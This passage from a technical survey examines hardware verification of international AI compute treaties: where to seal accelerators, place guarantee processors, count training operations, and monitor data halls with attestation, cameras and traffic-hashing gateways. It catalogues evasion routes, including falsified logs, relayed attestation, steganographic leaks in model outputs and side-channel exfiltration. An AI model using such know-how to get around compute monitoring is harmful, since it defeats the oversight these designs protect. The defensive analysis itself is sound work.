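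Receipts from before the repair should remain valid after the old identity is revoked, but a thief with the old key could sign a false receipt and backdate it. The verifier can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of every genuine receipt before the enclosure opens, then rejecting any receipt signed with the old key whose fingerprint isn't on record. Petrie and Aarne propose public blockchains as one way to show that data existed by a certain time, and that method would work for these fingerprints.

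Other machines need updating as well. Each guarantee processor that looks up public keys in a local table needs a new table, or it will keep accepting the old identity. In a data centre with no outside connection, somebody would have to carry the update in. Neighbouring enclosures should also replace any session keys they shared with the opened one.

When a training run resumes after a repair, its operation count has to include the operations performed before the repair. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an accelerator starts a new session with its memory cleared and its counter at zero. Suppose a training run is limited to 10²⁶ operations and a repair interrupts it at 9 × 10²⁵. If the owner could reload the saved model as ordinary data, the repaired machine would allow another 10²⁶. The saved model therefore needs a signed record of the operations already used to train it, which the new session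 adds to its own count.

After all this, the machine still needs an ordinary health test. Nvidia recommends running one after servicing a GB200 system, and the test takes about 20 minutes. Measuring a PUF wall at several temperatures could easily take longer.

### The unit each service design favours

Cerebras, Nvidia and Google didn't design their machines for sealing, so these conclusions are inferred from the way technicians repair them now.

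The best unit to seal on the CS-4 is the backpack, with repairs done at a depot. The backpack already comes out in one piece, and the parts a technician would most want to reach are outside it. The main drawback is that the backpack would have to go to the depot for every upgrade of the input-output modules. With a CS-3, the whole chassis would have to go, even for a failed pump or power supply.

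Vera Rubin and the GB300 are both easiest to service by the compute tray. Vera Rubin's encryption makes tray-sized enclosures possible, but the GB300's exposed NVLink cables require an enclosure around the rack. The best compromise is probably to put sealed trays inside an outer shell and have inspectors present whenever the shell is opened.

An Ironwood pod could tolerate slow repairs to sealed racks only if few were needed. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of the machines in a TPU v4 pod fail each day, where a machine is one TPU tray with its host. At that rate, an Ironwood pod, with 2,304 machines, would have 1.8 failures a day. Some would need no new parts. But if all of them required opening a sealed rack, each extra day of waiting would take nearly two more cubes out of service, and a nine-day delay would use up all 16 spare cubes. If repairs waited for weekly inspections, the average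 wait would be three and a half days, which would take about six cubes out of service.

A TPU tray sealed together with its host is a better fit, since a technician could replace the pair and return the whole cube to service. The two are in separate drawers, so they would need either a shared shell or an encrypted connection. The links to other TPUs would also need encryption. If Google doesn't provide that encryption, the rack is the smallest unit that could work, and it would need encryption devices on the fibres that leave it and inspectors on site.

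## Where the guarantee processor would sit

Whichever unit goes inside the wall, it needs a guarantee processor that can observe what the accelerators are doing. The processor can guarantee only what it observes inside a protected boundary. If data can reach an accelerator by a route the processor doesn't monitor, the processor's receipts will omit that data. If the processor relies on a sensor outside the enclosure, the owner can feed it false readings.

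Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a guarantee processor placed on the accelerator's data path so that everything entering or leaving passes through it. Programs arrive by the same path as data, so an interlock can block a forbidden job as well as record a permitted one. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need fewer trade secrets from the chip maker. But it has to keep up with the link's speed, and faster links in the next generation may make it obsolete. Ideally, the guarantee processor would only read from a buffer on the data path and control the encryption circuits, while other hardware did the high-speed work.

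An interlock observes an accelerator's inputs and outputs, but not the arithmetic in between. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. They would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the units that do the computing) on a Blackwell GPU. To do this, it needs data from the accelerator's memory. Network cards and other plug-in devices can often read this memory directly, but a sophisticated attacker might falsify the data in transit. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential mode also blocked such reads by other companies' devices. The mode that encrypts NVLink would therefore also prevent an outside guarantee processor from checking the work, unless Nvidia made an exception.

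### The candidate places

The table compares five places in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The data rates count both directions and are derived from Nvidia's specifications. The last column is partly inferred from service manuals for related machines.

| Place | What it can observe | Data rate | Who makes it | Replaceable on site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core on the GPU die | Everything in the GPU | 22 TB/s from memory, 3.6 TB/s over NVLink | Nvidia | Only with the GPU |
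| Network adapter | One GPU's traffic to other racks | 0.4 TB/s | Nvidia, or a large customer such as Amazon | Yes, by a technician |
| Management module | Power, temperature, firmware and start-up | Low | Many firms | Yes, by a technician |
| NVLink switch chip | About 1/36 of the traffic between GPUs | 7.2 TB/s | Nvidia | Yes, with its tray |
| Rack controller | Reports from other parts | Low | No standard maker | Yes, if outside the sealed trays |

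A guarantee processor on the accelerator die could observe the most. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU already has 10 to 40 small processor cores for managing the chip. Some of these run the GPU System Processor, which has access to the whole GPU, including its memory controllers. Such a core could not inspect data at 22 terabytes per second, but it could take samples and read the chip's performance counters. An attacker would have to alter the die to interfere with it.

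The GPU also has a protected way to sign reports. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, the GPU derives its signing key from both a secret built into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different key. But only Nvidia can authorize new firmware for these cores, and the design is largely secret, so a government that didn't trust Nvidia would have little reason to trust a guarantee processor there.

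A processor in the memory stacks next to the GPU could observe almost as much, and another company would make it. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add computing to their memory, but Petrie and Aarne found little or no programmable logic in current products.

Petrie and Aarne consider the **network adapter** the most promising component for third parties to modify. It already has encryption circuits and programmable processors, and it can read GPU memory when the system allows. Amazon puts its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, so the owner doesn't have to use Nvidia's. Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)*, which covers a related GB200 machine, includes a procedure for swapping the ConnectX-8 module. The adapter's weakness in a rack-scale machine is that NVLink traffic bypasses it.

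Vera Rubin also has a BlueField-4 processor in each compute tray. Nvidia says that in its BlueField Astra architecture, the BlueField "controls all network I/O to and from the compute node". Each ConnectX-9 adapter connects directly to the BlueField, which sets the adapter's rules without involving the tray's main CPUs. However, the workload's traffic to other racks still goes through the ConnectX-9 adapters, so the BlueField can restrict that traffic without observing its contents. Astra also leaves the BlueField under the cloud provider's control, and that control would have to pass to the guarantee processor.

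**The management module.** A server has a small computer that starts the machine, monitors its power and temperature, and updates its firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, publishes a standard for putting these functions on a removable card, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). According to Petrie and Aarne, NVL72 trays use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical interfaces.

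Rival governments would find it easier to supply their own hardware here than in any of the other four places. Flex (2025) sells DC-SCM cards built from other companies' chips, and Antmicro (2025), an engineering firm, has published an open-source design with reprogrammable logic. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* treats replacing the card as a routine procedure, though it covers only a single server. The Open Compute Project's *Project Argus* (2023) specification already includes intrusion detection and a root of trust (a protected circuit that holds keys and checks firmware).

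The module is not on the main data path. Its link to the motherboard carries mostly low-speed signals (Antmicro, 2026), and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could more easily falsify what the module reads. The module would be a good place to run the enclosure's sensors and collect reports from other parts, but a poor place for an interlock.

**The scale-up switch.** The NVLink switches carry the traffic that doesn't pass through the network adapters. According to Nvidia, each Vera Rubin switch tray has four switch chips, for a total of 36 across nine trays. Each chip handles traffic at 18 times the rate of one GPU's network connection but carries only a fraction of each GPU's traffic, so a full record would require combining reports from all nine trays. If NVLink encryption is on, a switch without the keys could record only how much data moved and where it went. This makes the switch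 more useful on a GB300 rack, where NVLink is probably unencrypted, than on Vera Rubin.

**The rack controller.** A rack controller could read the power shelves and leak detectors and collect reports from every tray. To work as an interlock, it would have to carry all traffic entering and leaving the rack. In a Vera Rubin rack, that traffic can reach 28.8 terabytes per second, the combined capacity of the 72 GPUs' network connections. It makes more sense for the controller to keep records for guarantee processors elsewhere in the rack.

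Passive taps are another option. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident devices that record random samples of what accelerators send and receive, with one tap per accelerator or perhaps one per server. A passive tap doesn't slow jobs down, but it can't block them. Placement still matters, because a tap on a server's network cards would miss NVLink traffic, just as an interlock there would.

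### Placing it in each machine

Cerebras, Nvidia and Google have not described guarantee processors for these machines, so the placements below are inferred from published layouts. In each case, the interlock has to cover every data link that crosses the enclosure wall.

In an NVL72 rack, the network adapters provide about a tenth of the bandwidth that leaves a compute tray, and NVLink provides the rest. The 72 GPUs could train a model together without any of the data they exchange passing through a network adapter. If each tray has its own enclosure, this is a serious gap, and something has to monitor NVLink where it leaves the tray. The natural place to do this is on the GPU die, so a verifier would need Nvidia's help.

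An enclosure around the whole rack avoids the problem because NVLink never crosses its wall. In this respect, a larger enclosure makes the guarantee processor easier to build. Other traffic crosses the wall through the ConnectX adapters, the BlueField processors and the management ports, and guarantee processors on those parts could treat the rack as one very large accelerator. An outside team might be able to equip a GB300 rack already in service by replacing its network cards, though it would also need to deal with the BlueFields and management ports.

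The CS-4 is the simplest case, because all of a wafer's network traffic passes through the programmable, field-upgradeable input-output modules on two of its edges. If the two edges split the 300 gigabytes per second equally, each carries 150, which is within the 100 to 200 that Petrie and Aarne specify for the encryption hardware in their design. They also favor programmable chips for this job because outsiders can inspect the configuration a chip loads, the chip's regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot, and varying the configuration among equivalent versions makes many hardware backdoors impractical.

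Being programmable is also a risk, because an owner could load a configuration that reports false information. The guarantee processor would have to approve every update, and any management connection that could load programs onto the wafer would need monitoring too. Delay is another concern. Data take about 2 microseconds to go directly from one wafer to another, so an extra microsecond from an interlock would be noticeable. Xie and colleagues already consider network delay a bottleneck for some ways of dividing a model.

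In an Ironwood system, a guarantee processor could observe very different things at the host, the chip and the optical switches. The host supplies the TPUs' programs, but the TPUs exchange data among themselves without going through it. Based on the bandwidths given earlier, only about 3% of the data that can leave a tray and its host passes through the host. A guarantee processor at the host could identify the program the TPUs were supposed to run, but would miss nearly all the data they exchanged.

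The TPU chip has its own router, so a guarantee processor beside that router could monitor all six links, at a combined 1.2 terabytes per second, but only Google could put it there. The optical switches are the least suitable interlocks, because they redirect light without reading the data. Their controllers could still sign a record of which racks were connected, and a verifier could compare that record with the declared job.

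If the enclosure goes around the TPU rack, separate devices on the 96 outgoing fibres could encrypt the links and act as interlocks. Traffic from the 16 hosts to the data-centre network would also need monitoring. One rack would then have over a hundred monitored connections, compared with two edges on a wafer.

### One processor per rack or many

A single guarantee processor for a whole rack would mean one key to protect, one device to audit and one report to check. But an attacker who compromised it could falsify the records of all 72 GPUs. With one processor per compute tray, the attacker would have to compromise 18 processors to do the same.

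A single processor would also have far more to check. If it recomputed the work of one streaming multiprocessor in each of 72 Blackwell GPUs, it would need 72/192, or 38%, of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU. A chip that powerful would be hard to keep small and simple enough for outsiders to audit. A processor for four GPUs would need about 2%.

The comparison is less one-sided for failures. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks and 1% of guarantee processors fail each year. With one processor per rack, ten failures would stop 720 GPUs in total. With one per tray, 180 failures would also stop 720 GPUs, but only four at a time, and a technician could swap each sealed tray for a spare. A rack with a single processor would need a backup inside the wall. Petrie and colleagues recommend keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.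 This separation matters more when one processor is responsible for a whole rack, since otherwise one software flaw could destroy 72 GPUs.

### Voting among processors

To guard against a corrupt manufacturer, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting guarantee processors from different makers in the same device, giving them the same instructions and comparing their answers. Three of them could settle a disagreement by majority vote. Suppose that each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. An attacker needs two to control the vote, and the chance of that is

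3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

If all three processors had to approve every job, an attacker would need to compromise all three to get a forbidden job through, and the chance of that is one in a million. But a single compromised processor could then stop legitimate work, and the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3%. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk of sabotage. Requiring unanimity seems reasonable for signed statements about past use, because a refusal only leads to an investigation. Majority voting is safer for a system that can stop the accelerators.

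Voting helps only if the processors fail independently. Three chips from different makers could still fail together if they ran the same flawed checking program or received the same false reading from one sensor. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require links between secure facilities to use two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. The processors could also sit in different places in the rack. For example, a government could supply the management module and compare the power measured there with the work that a processor on the GPU reported.

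### A missing or replaced member

Suppose 17 of a rack's 18 trays send signed reports and the last one sends nothing. It might have failed, or somebody might be using it for hidden work. The rack could keep running in either case, because Nvidia designed Vera Rubin racks to run with trays missing. The verifier therefore needs a signed list of members and a report from each of them for every time period, and it counts any gap as unexplained capacity.

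The other trays can also stop exchanging data with the missing one. On the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested, a GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation passes. A rack could apply the same rule to each tray and repeat the check regularly, so that a tray without a recent report would lose the keys it needs to communicate with the others.

A replacement is harder to detect than an absence. An altered machine can forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and return the answer as its own. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented machines that repeats its checks about every 72 minutes and requires each machine to answer from the same internet address each time. That may deter a dishonest provider, but a state that owned the data centre could give another machine the same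 address, and 72 minutes is long enough to do some work between checks.

A sealed tray is better defended if the parts inside can check one another's keys. When the inspectors close the enclosure, each guarantee processor could record the identities of its GPUs and stop signing if one changed. An authorized repair would need a new record.

### Counting operations without counting twice

Reports from many processors are useful only if somebody can combine them, because a single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication even when it is part of a forbidden training run. But combining complete logs would be impractical. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of log per second, so 100,000 accelerators would produce about a gigabyte per second, and every guarantee processor would need a copy of all of it.

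For a limit on training operations, a much smaller summary is enough. Petrie and Aarne's method has four steps:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on to clear its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a random session ID and sets that session's operation count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its whole log in front. The log lists every source that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
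4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B and C. B performs 1,000 more and C performs 500. Both send their results to D, which performs 300.

| Source | Log from B | Log from C | D's final log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
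| B | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| C | – | 500 | 500 |
| D | – | – | 300 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,500 | 3,800 |

If B and C had sent only their totals, D would have reported 3,000 + 2,500 + 300 = 5,800 and counted A's work twice. If A later performs another 4,000 operations for a different job, D's log stays at 2,000 for A, because the later work could not have influenced D's result.

The log can become outdated if the accelerator keeps working while it sends a long stream of data. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock add an allowance for extra operations to the count when the stream begins, and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. New incoming data would wait until the stream had finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up as data pass from one accelerator to the next, because each receiver keeps the highest count instead of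 adding the counts together.

An owner could also try to hide earlier work in data from outside, such as a saved, half-trained model. One defence is to require an auditor to vouch for outside data, which the log identifies by a digital fingerprint. Another is to delay the data. If each session can perform at most 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten sessions and at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop an owner from splitting one job among clusters that run at the same time.

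The method assumes that each interlock has a count of the operations its accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving this count from performance counters, program code or power use. A cruder approach is to multiply the accelerator's top speed by the time it was on. ServeTheHome gives the top speed of a CS-4 wafer as 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so it could perform at most 2.2 × 10²² operations in a day. This approach would greatly overstate the work of a wafer that was often idle, but the guarantee processor would need little more than a reliable clock.

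Petrie and Aarne note that the count might also miss operations that produce data the accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training examples. This omission could be significant for training methods that generate many attempts and keep only a few.

### Applying the count to large machines

The method fails if data can move between accelerators without passing an interlock. Suppose one GPU in an NVL72 rack performs 900 operations and sends the result over NVLink to a second GPU, which performs 100 more and sends the answer to another rack. If the second GPU's network card has information only about its own GPU, it will report 100 operations instead of 1,000.

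In a sealed rack, the cards could instead share one session ID and one count for all 72 GPUs. Managing these would be a useful task for the rack controller. The shared count would include every operation that could have influenced the result. If the rack ran two unrelated jobs, however, the count for each would be too high because it would include the operations of both. An owner close to a legal limit would therefore have a reason to run each job on its own racks.

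Sharing a count also makes the logs smaller. With one entry per rack, the log for a million GPUs shrinks from roughly 30 to about 0.4 megabytes. This would matter on fast links, where many messages are small. Sending 30 megabytes over one GB300 GPU's NVLink connection would take about 33 microseconds, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured 3.7 microseconds for a short, unencrypted write between Blackwell GPUs. Sending only the changed entries would also help.

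A CS-4 pipeline of 40 wafers would need a log of only about a kilobyte. When backpacks are chained, a module that only forwards data should pass on the data's log without adding its own wafer's operations. This is safe only if that wafer can't decrypt the data.

If D's guarantee processor alone were compromised in the earlier example, it could delete the other entries, and D's result would appear to have taken 300 operations instead of 3,800. B and C could keep signed records of what they sent to D, so that inspectors could later find that D's log was missing its sources. This wouldn't work if a single compromised processor controlled the whole rack, which is another reason to prefer one per tray.

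The best arrangement on Vera Rubin is therefore probably one guarantee processor per tray, with access to the GPU dies, and a rack controller that combines the processors' reports. A CS-4 needs one guarantee processor per backpack. On a GB300 rack, guarantee processors on the network cards, with a shared count, may be the only design an outside team could add. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* extends this idea to an entire data centre by monitoring its uplink.

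### Standards for a machine made of many parts

Existing attestation standards cover machines with many parts. Usually, each part has its own root of trust, and a main root of trust on the motherboard or the DC-SCM card collects the reports and checks them. In the Internet Engineering Task Force's terms, such a machine is a composite device, and the part that collects the evidence is the lead attester.

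A single rack can produce many reports. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists five signers in one switch system, each with its own key. They cover the management controller, a programmable chip, the CPU's start-up firmware, the switch chip's firmware, and the boot software and settings. Four use SPDM, an industry protocol for requesting signed measurements from a device, and the fifth uses a trusted platform module, a standard security chip. If all nine switch trays in a rack followed this pattern, the verifier would have to check 45 reports, not counting any from the GPUs.

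A CPU and its GPUs can share one report. Intel's attestation service accepts combined evidence from a CPU and one or more GPUs. The network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* puts the GPUs' report in a spare field of the CPU's report, which the CPU then signs. Nobody can later substitute a report from another GPU without invalidating the signature.

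Nvidia's rack-wide attestation on Vera Rubin uses an industry standard called TDISP to decide which attached devices to trust. In a conference talk abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of Nvidia report inconsistent implementations among suppliers and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. They also list the problem of tying separate parts together to prevent relayed answers and substituted parts. A treaty verifier would face all of these problems with a more capable opponent.

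These systems attest to the identity of the hardware and the software it has loaded, but not to how many operations the hardware has performed. A guarantee processor could add that by the method that joins the CPU and GPU reports, placing a fingerprint of its operation log in the spare field before the hardware signs. One signed statement would then cover the machine, its software and its work. The verifier would still have to trust the guarantee processor's operation count, because the signature would show only that nobody had changed the log afterwards.

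## Treating the pod or the data hall as the boundary

Of the three machines, an Ironwood pod may need the largest boundary. If nothing encrypts the links between its racks, the enclosure has to contain all 144 of them and the optical switches. An enclosure of that size is a room. If the racks, switches and aisles fit into a space 25 metres long, 20 wide and 4 high, its walls, floor and ceiling have an area of

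2 × (25 × 20 + 25 × 4 + 20 × 4) = 1,360 square metres.

That is almost exactly the total area of 144 rack enclosures at 9.5 square metres each, so enclosing the whole room does not reduce the wall area. The room also needs a door that people use every day. An open door on a sealed rack is a sign of tampering, but in a data hall it may only mean that staff are arriving for a shift. The verifier therefore has to know who came in, what they carried and what they touched.

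### What replaces the shell

Around a pod or data hall, people can do much of the monitoring that seals and sensors do on a rack. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are at the facility at all times to catch any tampering with the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a lighter version, with cameras watching the chips, controls at the perimeter, and inspectors checking that a random sample of registered chips is still there. In 2025, it rated this approach as already technically feasible and secure mechanisms on the chips themselves as at least two years away. The main obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

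*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts nuclear inspection methods to AI chips and identifies three layers of defence against tampering at declared sites. It tentatively concludes that the whole system is highly reliable, but this conclusion rests on nuclear precedent rather than a trial in a data centre.

Cameras have the same weakness as any other sensor in a building the suspect controls. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that the cameras must be tamper-evident, that somebody has to check them on site, and that a sophisticated attack could still get around them. Inspectors can also study a building's design and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, but this is much harder for a building that already exists.

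Operators have to bring in spare parts and take out failed ones. Inspectors at the door could X-ray incoming parts and compare the images with those of a known-good example, as laboratories already do to find counterfeit electronics. The network connection needs a permanent monitor because data cross it all the time.

No finished American standard covers all of this for AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing equipment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to later work.

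### Attestation for a whole data centre

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes building on the attestation that chips already offer. (Aarne also co-wrote the flexHEG reports.) The proposal has three steps:

1. Extend attestation from separate CPUs, GPUs and network chips to the whole data centre, so that signed reports cover its configuration and the code it is running.
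2. Add physical security that outsiders can verify, such as tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and access controls whose records they can check.
3. Let regulators, customers or other governments use this evidence to test particular claims without seeing the model itself.

An operator could then show that it was continuously meeting its security obligations, or that a model had a particular architecture, such as one that reasons in human-readable text.

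Only the first step can draw on much existing technology today. Attestation and confidential computing exist for individual devices, in what Aarne calls a patchwork. The other steps need research. They also need standards, because governments can't require or negotiate something nobody has defined precisely. Ruiloba Portilla, whom Aarne mentored, reviewed existing standards as groundwork for such a definition.

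The verifier has to trust the cameras, the access records and, above all, the chips that sign the reports. That may be reasonable for a regulator checking a domestic company, but it is much harder to accept for a government whose rival designed the chips or has had them in its own building for years. An ordinary attestation identifies the machine and its code but not its location, so the verifier has to rely on the cameras to confirm that the machine giving the answers is the one in the hall.

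### Recording traffic without a trusted chip

Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recommends that the field strongly de-prioritize building processors that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

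If Cankaya is right, this is also a serious problem for a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the processor small and open to audit, and having rival makers duplicate it. Cankaya keeps the duplication but gives each side its own computer, so neither has to trust the other's.

The system records traffic at the ordinary network link of each monitored group of machines, where requests come in and answers go out. It works as follows:

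1. A simple network tap copies the traffic and computes hashes, which are digital fingerprints that reveal nothing useful about the data.
2. A glass splitter sends the same hashes to the operator and the verifier. The operator recomputes them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The operator stores the original traffic, or a means of reproducing it, with a list saying what each part was.
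4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The operator feeds those data into an isolated auditing room inside the data centre. It contains at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
6. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and tests whether it was allowed.
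7. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the computers' results differ, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a fault. Cankaya considers it essential that they agree in advance on how to investigate. An operator who could blame every mismatch on a malfunction could cheat with little risk, but treating every bug as a violation would soon end the agreement.

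Cankaya says tamper-evident seals and physically unclonable functions are helpful, but doubts that either will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, "if ever". The draft instead divides the equipment by how closely someone has to watch it.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | The outer perimeter, people entering and leaving, the devices they handle, the wiring of taps and sensors, and suspicious signals from the servers |
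| Inspected at random | Splitters and other simple optical parts, the verifier's sensors, the origin of each device, and any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Chips that the relying side did not make and assemble at home, and software that it neither wrote nor can formally prove correct |

The boundary can be smaller than a data hall. For running models, Cankaya suggests drawing it around pods of a few hundred accelerators, which would keep the heavy traffic inside. For training, the boundary may have to include the whole cluster, unless taps can also sample the much faster links between machines. A training run spread over several data centres, like Gemini 2.5's, would need several guarded buildings and monitors on the links between them.

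Nobody has built the complete system, although parts of it exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 devices to tap and record its trading network in Frankfurt. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small language model in software. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so without exact reproduction an honest operator could fail the check. Cankaya is aiming for a retrofit that takes weeks or months and costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. The draft calls its own account of possible attackers under-developed.

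As with random inspections of enclosures, small violations are the hardest to catch. According to Cankaya, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, regardless of cluster size. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 0.1% of the records represents the output of 100 accelerators.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya and four colleagues describe the recording device in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They place it where the data centre meets the outside world, just after the operator's equipment has decrypted incoming traffic. A tap that only made copies would not be enough, because an operator could hide messages in the parts of network traffic that nobody reads. The gateway therefore cleans the traffic as well as recording it:

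1. The operator's device and the verifier's device each commit to a random number, then reveal it. Combining the two gives a number that neither side could have chosen.
2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite fields in each packet that an operator could otherwise fill freely.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
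4. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier, with a copy to the operator.

Both sides can observe the output through splitters, so each can check that the other's equipment followed the rules.

The paper gives a design and estimates but no hardware results. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times too slow for the 100-gigabit links common at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have built cleaning devices that reach that speed, so the shortfall is probably an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

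A harder problem is that an AI model's answers can carry hidden data. If the verifier can repeat a computation only approximately, the operator can hide a message in the leftover variation. In the worst case, with 200,000 GPUs all producing text at full speed, the paper estimates a leak of 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak, which is why the rounding work is so important.

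The gateway also can't monitor what happens inside. It stops the export of a secret training run's result but not the run itself, and unlike a guarantee processor, it doesn't count operations. The design assumes that every other route out of the building is closed. The table compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | Evidence the verifier receives | What exists so far | What has to be trustworthy |
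|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne | Signed reports from the hardware, camera images and access records | Attestation for separate devices | The chips' keys and firmware, and the cameras |
| Cankaya | Hashes from each monitored group, and results from repeated samples | Separate components and small demonstrations | The verifier's own computer, simple optical parts and physical monitoring |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* | Hashes of everything crossing the data centre's edge | A design and a slow simulation | The same, with no other way out of the building |

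### Ordinary repairs and any accelerator

Repair is much simpler in a guarded room than in a sealed rack, because technicians can replace a failed tray without waiting for somebody to open and reseal the rack. At the 1.8 failures a day estimated earlier for an Ironwood pod, inspectors would need to check at most about 13 incoming trays or hosts a week, which a small team at the door could manage.

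A room also works with any accelerator. The verifier doesn't need Google to add encryption to a TPU or Nvidia to update the firmware of a GB300, because the unencrypted links stay inside the room. An NVLink switch can still do arithmetic, and optical switches can still rearrange the racks between jobs. When the operator buys a new generation of hardware, the walls, cameras and gateway can stay. This makes a room the quickest option for the machines that are hardest to seal, provided that the two governments can agree on access.

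### People inside and a host outside

If the boundary is a guarded room, every technician, cleaner and engineer who works inside is a possible accomplice. One person who gets past the controls could reach any of a pod's 9,216 chips, compared with four in a sealed tray. Camera monitoring would have to distinguish tampering from legitimate daily repairs. An employee could also carry results out by reading a secret model's answer on a screen and remembering it, which a gateway would not record.

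At this size, inspectors wouldn't need to choose rooms at random. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would fit into about 11 rooms, each holding the equivalent of one Ironwood pod, so inspectors could staff every room. Whether they catch a cheat would then depend on how well they monitor each room.

The host state has an even larger advantage, since it controls the building, the electricity and the inspectors' visas. In the earlier example, a state with 50 teams needed 28 days to break open all its rack enclosures. If the accelerators were protected only by guarded rooms, the state could expel the inspectors and control the whole fleet the same day. Everyone would know, but nothing in the room would disable the accelerators. A guarded room can therefore support claims about past use, but it can't enforce a commitment about future use unless the accelerators also have smaller, tamper-responsive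 enclosures.

Other states would then have to rely on political or military pressure. If the problem were only lost confidence in the monitoring, states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it, which is one fallback in *The Closing Window* (2026). This is easy to check, but the states would lose all their income from running models.

Better guarding in one hall may also push cheating elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared use of known clusters as a separate problem from undeclared clusters, which could be in a secret building or in another part of the same data centre. A rational cheat would choose whichever was less likely to be detected, so inspectors who guard one hall also need access to the neighbouring ones.

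### Closing the other ways out

Radio, power lines and the building's pipework can all carry signals, so monitoring the network connection isn't enough. MIRI's 2026 survey of such channels proposes limiting them to a few kilobits per second, because removing them would be far more expensive. Its example combines shielding, filters, deliberate noise, sensors and surprise inspections around a group of eight NVL72 racks. The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This excludes guards and inspections, which could cost far more. For example, dismantling a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

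The survey took three weeks and drew on published literature, and nobody has tested the combined defences. Its optimistic conclusion also depends on the operator wanting to hide any cheating, since each extra layer adds another chance of detecting it.

How useful the limit is depends on what the operator wants to send. At 5 kilobits per second, sending the 1.6-trillion-parameter model from earlier sections at four bits per parameter would take about 40 years, so the limit would stop the theft of a large model. It would also make training across several sites impractical. But the same channel could carry around 100 words of text a second, which is plenty for a state that wants a secret model's written answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* raises the same concern about secret work with short results, and says that defending against it requires separate checks on what the accelerators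 are doing.

The verifier also has to choose how much equipment to put behind each set of defences. With smaller groups, fewer machines can communicate unobserved, but the verifier has to buy more walls and filters.

### When a machine leaves the room

A sealed tray keeps its guarantee processor wherever it goes, but a tray protected only by a guarded room loses that protection when it leaves, and it will work just as well in a warehouse. Every tray that leaves such a room for repair therefore needs an escort or a temporary seal until it reaches another monitored site.

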